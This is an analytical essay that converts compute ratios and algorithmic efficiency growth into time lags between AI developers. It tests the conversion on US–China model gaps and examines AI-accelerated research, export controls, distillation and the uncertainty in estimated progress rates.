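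The rare large gains matter because a tenfold gain closes a tenfold compute gap in one step. Take the extreme case, in which progress averages threefold a year but consists entirely of tenfold jumps that arrive at random and reach everyone at once. Since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3, there has to be one jump every 2.1 years on average. The follower needs only one, so with fixed hardware its mean wait is 25 months, exactly as before. But the chance that the jump comes within *t* years is

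1 − e^(−*t*/2.1),

which is 21% for six months. Half the time the follower waits less than 17 months, and about 15% of the time it waits more than four years.

When progress comes in small gains, the follower is very unlikely to close the gap early by luck. If the same average came from twofold gains, the follower would need four of them, and the chance of getting four within six months is under 1%. If it came from 1.2-fold gains, the follower would need 13, and the chance would be about one in 60,000. Actual progress is a mixture of steady improvement and jumps. If half of it is steady and half comes in tenfold jumps, the chance of closing the gap within six months is 11%.

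Hardware growth limits how long the follower might have to wait. At *g* = 5, its own chips close the gap in 17 months even without algorithmic progress. It has the same 21% chance of closing the gap within six months, a roughly even chance of waiting the full 17, and a mean wait of about 12 months.

This assumes that everyone gets a new method at the same time. If the leader finds a tenfold gain and hides it, the ratio of effective compute rises from 10 to 100 and the lag doubles until others learn the method. If the follower makes the discovery instead, it catches up at once. Amodei didn't think DeepSeek had made such a discovery with DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that a model trained for an eighth of the cost of American models a year older would have been on trend, with a factor of 4 for the year's progress and a factor of 2 because the model was somewhat worse. He was struck that a Chinese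 company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

A new kind of training can also narrow the gap between rivals for a while. When Amodei was writing, developers had just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Spending on it was so low that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pre-trained model could afford that. He expected this period to end as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. During such a period, a ratio based on total compute overstates the lag in whatever skills the new training improves.

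Important inventions don't always look like jumps when they arrive. The Transformer gave only about a sixfold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison, and its advantage grew as models got larger. A follower watching for a sudden tenfold gain could have missed it.

### When progress speeds up

If *a* changes continuously during the wait, the lag *T* for a follower with fixed hardware is the solution of

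∫₀ᵀ ln *a*(*t*) d*t* = ln *R*.

When *a* is constant, the integral is *T* ln *a*, which gives the original formula. Suppose that ln *a* starts at ln 3 and doubles every year, so that the yearly rate is threefold now, ninefold in a year and 81-fold in two. The integral is then ln 3 × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2. Setting this equal to ln 10 gives 2^*T* = 2.45, so *T* is 15.5 months, compared with 25 months at a constant threefold rate.

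Acceleration shortens the time gap even more for larger compute ratios. A hundredfold gap takes 50 months to close at the constant rate but under 24 at the accelerating one, because the second factor of ten takes only 8 months. If the follower's hardware also grows fivefold a year, the acceleration matters much less, and a tenfold gap closes in 9 months instead of 10.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The speed-up came from a new kind of training and may be mostly limited to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

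More recently, AI itself seems to have become a cause of faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. It looked at internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

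Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would prefer to the best human team working without AI. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

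The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tests are also weighted towards tasks with clear answers. METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this limit matters, though it may be temporary.

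### Who gets the faster progress

METR's factor describes the overall pace of progress, which is proportional to ln *a* + ln *g* if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If the pace doubles while hardware growth stays the same, ln *a* must much more than double. Starting from *a* = 3 and *g* = 5, *a* would have to rise to 45. This is a bigger change than a year of the accelerating example above produces, and according to AP (2026), METR compared the pace with that of only a year earlier.

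How the lag changes depends on whether the follower speeds up too. In the table, the leader has 10 times the follower's compute, hardware grows fivefold a year on both sides, and their methods were equal until the acceleration began. Each lag is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's level at that date.

| Pace compared with before | Implied *a* | Lag if both speed up | Lag after a year if only the leader does |
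|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 1.4 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| 1.7 | 20 | 6 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 | 22 |
| 2.9 | 500 | 4 | 33 |

If both rivals speed up, the lag is divided by the factor in the first column. If only the leader speeds up, to twice the old pace, the follower needs two years to repeat each of the leader's years, so its lag grows by 12 months a year. For the same compute ratio, METR's central estimate could therefore mean a lag of either 5 months or 22 months a year from now.

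The bottom rows imply rates that are hard to believe for training in general. Nobody has shown that the compute needed for a given capability falls 500-fold a year across a broad range of skills. More likely, progress has been faster on checkable tasks than on others, so a pace measured on those tasks overstates the change in *a*.

If only the leader sped up, the backward lag measured from test scores would stay at 10 months for the first 10 months, because the follower would still be reaching levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Meanwhile, the follower would be falling further behind the leader's current model. So a steady lag in published scores during 2026 is weak evidence that the follower has sped up too.

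METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help its competitors move faster. Lifland and colleagues, however, expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

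Faster progress can help the follower even if methods take time to leak. The lag with a delay of *d* years was (ln *R* + *d* ln *a*) / (ln *a* + ln *g*). Raising *a* shortens this lag whenever *d* is less than ln *R* / ln *g*, the time the follower would need to close the gap through hardware growth alone. For a tenfold ratio and *g* = 5, that is 17 months. If methods arrive half a year late, raising *a* from 3 to 9 cuts the eventual lag from 12.6 months to 10.7. If they arrive two years late, the same increase lengthens the lag from about 20 months to 21. The leader benefits from faster research only if it can keep its methods secret for well over a year, much longer than it took rivals to copy reasoning models.

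### Whether compute limits the acceleration

Better AI could do more research, which would make AI better still. Whether this cycle can sustain itself without more chips depends on what Epoch AI calls the returns to research, *r*, defined so that doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Suppose AI does all the work and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, but there is twice as much labour to do it, so progress continues at the same speed. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research and arrives in 71% of the time, and the one after that is faster still. If *r* is a half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

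Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI's essay, they could be too low because they are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, and a faster rate such as tenfold would imply higher returns. They could also be too high because they are calculated as if research produced all of the progress. If much of it came from training the same few designs on ever more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not have produced that part. The researchers would also struggle to test their ideas, because many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

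The replies to this are reasonable too. AI researchers might find methods that work much better at the same compute, or improve the data and the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. Forethought adds that the past is a poor guide if each increase in compute makes a new set of inventions possible, since the next set could be richer than the last. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, leans towards a strong bottleneck but gives about a 15% chance of software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year. He wrote that in February, before METR's study of Anthropic, which found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

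A compute bottleneck would slow both rivals, but probably the follower more. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can run roughly a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. Each copy is also less productive because the company has less compute for experiments. The follower's own research would therefore speed up less than the leader's, and it would depend even more on leaks of the leader's methods.

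## Testing the conversion on the United States and China

The United States and China are the natural test of the lag formula because outsiders have estimated both the compute ratio between them and the lag. If the United States has ten times as much compute, methods improve threefold a year, and China adds no hardware, the formula puts China 25 months behind. Measured lags since 2023 have averaged about seven months. China has been adding hardware, which accounts for much of the difference. The rest depends on the compute ratio used and on how reliable the measured lags are.

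### Which chips to count

Pilz and Khan's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives several ratios of US to Chinese compute. In its December 2026 projections, the ratio between the two countries' top five developers is 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. Counting chips by location gives about 11 to 1. Counting them by the user's home country lowers this to 8.1 to 1, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The ratio falls to 6.2 to 1 for memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data in and out of memory.

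Each ratio suits a different question. Chip location matters most if a government might cut off foreign customers, and the user's home country better reflects what Chinese developers can train today. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model runs, because the chips have to keep reading its parameters from memory as it writes. It therefore also matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempted solutions. The ratio for the top five developers is closest to what the formula needs, because it leaves out chips that nobody uses for frontier models, but it still combines five companies that train their models separately.

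Other recent figures fall within the same range. Parrack uses 9 to 1, and the China analyst Dan Wang gives roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Choosing between these national ratios changes the estimated time gap by only a few months.

The choice of company matters more. OpenAI has about 1.8 million chip equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as several slower ones. Seed, ByteDance's AI research arm, has about 350,000, and DeepSeek has about 35,000. The table gives the lag in months for each ratio at *a* = 3.

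| Comparison | Compute ratio | Lag with fixed hardware | Lag with hardware growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Seed | 5.1 | 18 | 7 |
| Countries, memory bandwidth | 6.2 | 20 | 8 |
| Countries, home of the user | 8.1 | 23 | 9 |
| Top five developers | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Countries, location of chips | 11 | 26 | 11 |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | 51 | 43 | 17 |

The bottom row is a poor prediction. DeepSeek has a tenth of Seed's chips, so it should be ten months behind Seed and 17 behind OpenAI, even with its hardware growing fivefold a year. But in spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, though it may not have tested Seed's best model. To get eight months from a ratio of 51, *a* would have to be about 74.

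### From a stock of chips to a training run

DeepSeek could do this because a company's stock of chips is a poor predictor of the size of its largest training run. OpenAI uses most of its chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions. Suppose a leader has 1,000 chips and uses 700 to serve customers, while a follower has 100 and uses 40. The leader has ten times as many chips, but only five times as many left for research and training. Experiments then use most of what remains, as the earlier figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai showed.

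A rough calculation shows how little of its hardware a developer needs to train a single model. If a chip equivalent is about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and the chips average 40% of their peak speed, DeepSeek's 35,000 could do about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek could do that many operations in 55 days, and could repeat the training of its own V3.2-Exp in about three. OpenAI could repeat GPT-5's training in about a day if it used all its chips. No company could devote every chip to one run, and the calculation compares 2026 chips with 2025 models, but the times are short enough to leave a large margin.

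The formula should use the ratio between training runs, which varies even more than the ratio between stocks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out about a month after GPT-5 and was trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 used 4.4 times as much. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the ratio at 16. If xAI's Grok 4 represents the American side instead of GPT-5, the ratio to Kimi K2 Thinking is 119. With *a* = 3 and hardware growing fivefold a year, these three ratios give lags of 7, 12 and 21 months. Epoch AI labels the estimates for GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 "speculative", so even the smallest ratio may be well off.

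Chinese stocks of chips are also hard to count, because some are abroad and others were smuggled into the country. If the American total is about the same in both of Pilz and Khan's national counts, the drop from 11 to 8.1 means that Chinese companies use about a third more compute than there is in China. Including smuggling and remote access changes Sullivan's ratio far more, from 25 to 1 down to 2.5 to 1.

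The rentals are often legal. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance rented chips in Norway from a data-centre company through a Singaporean subsidiary, which supplied 73% of the data-centre company's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s provide roughly as much compute as 5,000 H100s, so this contract added little for a company of ByteDance's size. But there are other contracts, and *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was trying to map them in August. The release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

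By November, China's routes to Nvidia chips were narrowing. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had given its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million, which suggests that smuggling continues but falls far short of demand.

Lennart Heim, a compute-policy researcher who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the access and performance effects, has argued that export controls constrain a whole ecosystem more than a single model. The arithmetic above supports this. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one very good training run, but it will have more trouble serving hundreds of millions of users, running many experiments in parallel and supporting a dozen companies pursuing different approaches. If Heim is right, a compute shortage shows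 up least in the lag of a country's best model, so a short lag is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

But his argument has a limit, because the experiments a developer can't run this year would have produced next year's methods. A compute shortage in the ecosystem should therefore eventually hold back the best model too, unless its developer can get methods elsewhere.

### How far behind Chinese models are

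Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements, which tracks the best model from each country on its capability index. For every day from 2023 to December 2025, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at that level or below. Scores within one point count as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was 14 months at the start of the series, when no Chinese developer had yet matched GPT-4.

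CAISI also fits one scale to many tests. It used 16 tests and 35 models, and weighted cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds on any given task. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept two of them private, a precaution most estimates of the gap lack. Its trend lines for the two countries are roughly eight months apart, which agrees with its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.

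Several estimates from 2026 are shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Nearly all of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cybersecurity skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

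Estimates from the end of the year are longer again. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, without giving a method. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the lead as growing from 3–6 months to 9 months. Ahmed and Parekh were reacting to the same month of American restrictions, so their figures aren't independent. They are also closer to forecasts than to measurements, because any model tested by then had finished training before the restrictions could have had much effect.

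### What the measured lags get wrong

Some of the disagreement comes from the timing of releases. Developers release models only a few times a year, so the gap fluctuates even if the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose Chinese developers match an American model four months after its release and don't improve on their own model for another six. The gap is four months on the day of the Chinese release, grows to ten just before the next one, and averages seven. Headlines from different days can therefore give very different gaps even if neither side's pace has changed.

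The measured gap also depends on the starting date. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 counts from the release of the American model that scored about the same. Epoch AI counts from the day the American frontier moved past the Chinese score, which comes later and makes the gap shorter. scaling01 reported both kinds of figure for Kimi K3, so its estimate ranged from 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting smooth trends to the two countries' models gave 6.1 months, and a forward lag of 11 months for China as a whole to reach Mythos Preview. Trend lines are less sensitive to when individual models happen to be released, but they can hide a real change of pace.

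Release dates also don't show when a company began using a model privately. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Counting from February would lengthen scaling01's forecast for Moonshot from 8.6 months to 10. Chinese companies also delay their releases, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the true gap. scaling01 also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were probably withholding finished models in July because the rules for releasing them were unclear. If so, this explains some of the apparent catch-up that month.

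The choice of tests can distort the measured lag even more than dates can. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, the gap was eight months. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on well-known public tests. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, for example, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 78%.

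Moonshot likewise published results on 35 tests, of which 24 measured vision or work as an agent and none measured cybersecurity. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. Days later, the British and American institutes jointly tested its ability to attack software (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The assessment didn't convert these gaps into months, but a five-month lag in general capability evidently doesn't apply to every skill.

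SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 scores published by AI companies with independent measurements of the same models on the same tests. The companies' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies. Comparisons that use self-reported scores for both countries should therefore be fairly even. Comparisons can still be biased if companies choose which tests to report, or if an analyst compares a self-reported score for a Chinese model with an independent score for an American one.

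Even indexes built in good faith give different results. SPAR Research found that the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold with the metric. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's backward lag at about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index and about 5 months on Epoch AI's scale. Agent tasks and short programming tasks, which Chinese developers do well on, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

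News reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than as a time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which China's shortfall in test scores averaged 10–15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The percentage would shrink even if the lag stayed the same, so this decline doesn't by itself show that China is about to catch up.

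Suppose that the leader scores 50% on a test and the follower 40%, and that both then improve at the same steady pace, tripling their odds of a correct answer every year. After one year the scores are 75% and 67%, and after two they are 90% and 86%. The follower's shortfall, as a share of the leader's score, falls from 20% to 11% to 5%, even though the follower is still the same number of months behind. The shortfall shrinks because the leader has fewer questions left to get right. A harder test would widen the gap again, as CAISI's unpublished tests did.

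Score gaps on a scale without a ceiling are better, but they still need converting into time. Epoch AI found that the average four-month lag of open models in 2026 corresponded to a gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI needed more than eight months to improve by that much. The frontier must have been moving faster in 2026, so the same number of points corresponded to fewer months.

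Together, the measurements put Chinese models between four and nine months behind US models in general capability. Seven months is a reasonable central figure, but it is an average over several years, and the lag in a particular skill can be much longer.

### Running the formula backwards

Since the lag and the compute ratio both have estimates, the formula can supply the rate of progress that would make them agree. Rearranging it gives

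*a* × *g* = *R*^(12/*T*),

with *T* in months. A tenfold ratio and a seven-month lag give 10^(12/7), or about 52 a year. If *g* is 5, *a* is about 10. With Wang's figures, a ratio of 7 and a lag of 7.5 months (the middle of his range), the product is about 22 and *a* is about 4.5.

The measured lag is a backward lag, so *g* is the growth of American compute. At fivefold growth a year, American developers had about 1/2.6 as much compute seven months ago as they have now. A Chinese developer with a tenth of today's American compute therefore has about a quarter of what the Americans had then. If it matches their models from that date, its methods must be about four times as efficient as the American methods were then. A fourfold gain in seven months is about tenfold in a year.

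An *a* of 10 equals Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, but the match is weak evidence for the conversion because small changes to the inputs change the implied *a* a great deal. The table gives the implied *a* at *g* = 5. Its top row uses the ratio of training compute between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max.

| Compute ratio | Lag of 5 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
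| 7 | 21 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 4.3 |

Every lag and every ratio in the table has serious support in the measurements. But the yearly factor they imply runs from 1.4 to 50, a range about as wide as that of the published estimates, which the test was supposed to narrow.

The growth rate is uncertain too. Training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year over the long run, but GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4 had 29 months earlier. That is growth of 1.6-fold a year, which would raise *a* to about 32 with a tenfold ratio and a seven-month lag. The 1.6 is probably too low, because OpenAI trained a larger model, GPT-4.5, in between, and the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The example still shows that counting chips and counting operations in actual training runs may give different values of *g* for the same country in the same years.

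### Four explanations for one number

Hardware growth is the least controversial reason why the lag is shorter than 25 months. At *a* = 3, it lowers the prediction to 10 months, assuming only that Chinese compute has grown fast enough to keep the compute ratio near 10. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese training runs grew up to January 2025, though more slowly than others. The prediction differs from the measured average by about three months, which is small compared with the differences among the measurements.

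If that remaining gap is real, a fast catch-up rate could account for it, and *a* = 10 is well within the range that Ho and Scher consider plausible. But this explanation assumes that Chinese developers get new methods immediately. If methods reach them three months late, *a* has to be 60 to produce a seven-month lag at a tenfold compute ratio. If methods arrive six months late, *a* has to be about 13 million, which is implausible. So with a tenfold ratio and fivefold growth, either American methods leak within a few months or something besides shared methods is helping Chinese developers.

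Copying is the obvious candidate explanation. With the threefold benefit from distillation assumed earlier, a seven-month lag requires an *a* of only 1.6. The extra help need not all come from distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say Chinese developers get help from America through smuggled chips, distilled outputs, practice environments bought for reinforcement learning, spying, returning staff, and the use of American models in their own research. They distinguish this help from "homegrown" capability, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data.

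Similar-sized training runs would explain the short lag without any copying. At a ratio of 4.4, a seven-month lag requires an *a* of 2.5, close to the old estimate for pre-training. This explanation fits Heim's argument and what DeepSeek's small stock could do in two months. It also requires the Americans to be using much of their compute advantage for something other than their largest run.

Epoch AI's data give some support to each of these but don't settle which is right. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch's scale after 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Grok 3, which came out later, scored 138.7 after 3.5 × 10²⁶, almost 90 times as much. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 139.6 after 4.9 × 10²⁴. So developers can reach nearly the same score with very different amounts of compute, and DeepSeek's methods were at least as good as those OpenAI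 used for its open model seven months later. But the figure for R1 leaves out the compute used to generate any outputs it learned from, and OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for its best models.

A single measured lag gives only one equation for five unknowns: the catch-up rate, the growth of compute, the delay in methods, the value of copying and the ratio between actual training runs. Many combinations produce a seven-month lag, including *a* = 10 with no copying and *a* = 1.6 with a lot of it. A change in one of the inputs would help narrow these down, but more measurements of the same lag wouldn't help much.

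### Whether the lag will grow

American policy may be making such a change. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a new rule on Chinese companies while American AI developers were clamping down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If the seven-month lag comes from shared methods alone, ending distillation should not change it. If the lag comes from a low *a* and a threefold benefit from copying, ending distillation would return the effective ratio to 10 and raise the lag to 13 months, which is within Chhabra's estimate of 12 to 18 months without distillation.

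Based on the national ratios, losing rented chips should matter less, since moving from 8.1 to 11 lengthens the lag by only about a month, whether *a* is 3 or 10. But some companies would suffer much more than the average. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The time between Moonshot's releases is different from its lag behind American models, but the two are connected if Moonshot is one of the companies setting the Chinese frontier.

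The case for a widening lag rests mainly on hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, doubles its output to four million chips in 2027, an assumption it describes as very aggressive. Huawei would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 to 2% in 2027, so Nvidia's lead would grow from 25-fold to 50-fold. These figures cover only new chips and one Chinese company, so the ratio between the two countries' stocks would change more slowly. But Blablová and Rahman point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. A real cut-off from Nvidia's chips would therefore push them towards the Huawei figures.

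If *a* × *g* stays at 52, raising the ratio from 10 to 50 lengthens the lag only from 7 months to 12. Anthropic's hope of a 12 to 24 month lead, at a ratio of about 11, therefore also depends on stopping the copying. With *a* = 3 and *g* = 5, a 12-month lead requires methods to arrive three or four months late, which sounds achievable, but a 24-month lead requires them to arrive almost three years late. With *g* still at 5, a ratio of 11 would give only 18 months even if methods stopped improving.

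Parrack gives a different reason to expect the gap to widen, and one can't refute it by pointing to the past lag. Once AI systems do the research, a nine-to-one advantage in chips is also an advantage in labour. On this view, past lags were short because people did the research, and China has many good researchers. The argument depends on how much of the resulting progress leaks. It also depends on China not pooling its compute in one project while America's stays divided, a possibility that Parrack considers as an objection.

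So far, the evidence favors those who expect efficiency to keep closing the gap. If American compute had been growing fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, the lag should have lengthened by over two months a year. Instead, the gap AISI measured in cybersecurity narrowed between 2025 and 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open models in 2026 is shorter than its seven-month average for China since 2023. American companies' higher spending doesn't seem to have mattered much yet. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in a year with Alibaba's $53 billion over three. It also says that Chinese policymakers care more about building efficient models and using AI than about racing to general intelligence. If so, a lag at the frontier may concern them less than it concerns American policymakers.

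But efficiency that both countries share can't bring the lag to zero. To match American models with a tenth of the compute, Chinese developers would need methods ten times as efficient as the Americans' and would have to keep the Americans from adopting them, which is difficult for companies that publish their papers and model weights. The forecast also depends heavily on how capability is measured. In scaling01's trends, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never do on Epoch AI's scale.

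## How uncertainty in the rate spreads the lag

The comparison with China left the yearly factor *a* anywhere between 1.4 and 50, so a lag calculated from a single value of *a* looks far more precise than it is. Putting the whole range through the formula is better. For a tenfold compute ratio and fixed hardware, Ho's guess for Epoch AI (*a* = 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50) gives a lag of 12 months, with a range from 7 to 40.

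The lag always falls as *a* rises, so if there is a 10% chance that *a* is below 2, there is a 10% chance that the lag is over 40 months. Halving times are even easier to convert, because closing a tenfold gap always takes 3.32 of them. Multiplying the range of halving times in the preprint by Ho and colleagues by 3.32 gives a lag of 17 to 47 months, and the range in the published version gives 7 to 73 months.

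The table does the same for five estimates. Whitfill and colleagues derived theirs from growth in the length of software tasks AI models can complete, so it includes some of the gains from post-training, unlike the estimate in the first row.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Interval | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) | 27 (7 to 73) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | 22 (8 to 41) |
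| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 15 (7 to never) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 12 (7 to 40) |
| Scher's guess for MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 9 (5 to 40) |

The intervals have different confidence levels, so their widths aren't strictly comparable. The "never" in the third row comes partly from rounding. The paper puts the bottom of its range at 1, while Ho's later essay lists it as 2. With an unrounded figure of 1.4, the longest lag would be nearly seven years, and with 1.1 it would be 24 years. At the top of the range, a difference of 1 in the yearly factor would hardly change the lag.

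### Slow rates stretch the lag more than fast rates shorten it

In Ho's case, the slow end of the interval adds 28 months to the central lag and the fast end subtracts only 5, although 2 and 50 are both a factor of five away from 10. Measured in tenfold improvements a year, the rate is 0.3 when *a* is 2, 1 when *a* is 10 and 1.7 when *a* is 50, so the interval extends equally far on either side of the best guess. But a tenfold gap takes one tenfold improvement to close, so the lag in years is 1 divided by the rate, which gives 3.3 years, 1 year and 0.6 years.

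Journey times behave the same way. A 60-kilometre drive takes an hour at 60 km/h. Driving 42 km/h faster saves 25 minutes, but driving 42 km/h slower adds two hours and 20 minutes.

A small change in ln *a* changes the lag by ln *R*/(ln *a*)² times as much, in the opposite direction. The same small percentage change in the rate therefore moves the lag 11 times as much at *a* = 2 as at *a* = 10, and a third as much at *a* = 50 as at *a* = 10. Evidence against slow progress therefore narrows the range of lags much more than evidence against fast progress. Raising the bottom of Ho's interval from 2 to 3 would cut the longest lag from 40 months to 25, while lowering the top from 50 to 30 would only raise the shortest from 7 months to 8.

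### Why the average lag is a poor summary

Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 2 or 50. The lag is then either 40 months or 7, which averages 23.5 months. Using the average rate, 26, gives a lag of only 8.5 months. Averaging the logarithms of the rates gives an *a* of 10 and a lag of 12 months, which is still too short. The average lag is always longer than the lag at the average rate because slow rates add more to the lag than fast ones take off.

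The average lag may not exist. A common way to describe uncertainty about *a* is to treat ln *a* as normally distributed, which allows some chance that *a* is very close to 1. Values of ln *a* between 0.02 and 0.04 are about half as likely as values between 0.04 and 0.08, because the range is half as wide, but they give lags twice as long. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the average. The same is true of each further halving toward zero, so the total grows without limit.

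With a tenfold ratio and a normal distribution fitted to Ho's interval, the average lag is 18 months if the analyst excludes values of *a* below 1.1, 22 months if the cut-off is 1.01, and 25 months if it is 1.001. Nobody can measure *a* finely enough to choose between those cut-offs. The median stays just under 12 months in all three cases.

Ho and colleagues ran into a related problem when they estimated progress using only non-Transformer models. This left them with about half their data, and the 90% interval for the halving time was −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed for a given result was rising. The lag formula converts this interval to −39 to 27 months, which makes no sense as a lag.

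The halving time is 1 divided by the rate, so it grows without limit as the rate falls to zero and jumps to minus infinity as the rate turns negative. If Ho and colleagues sorted their resampled halving times and cut off both ends, as is usual, they removed the results closest to no progress and kept those with the fastest decline. It is safer to sort the rates first, then convert them to lags, recording the lag as "never" for any rate of zero or less.

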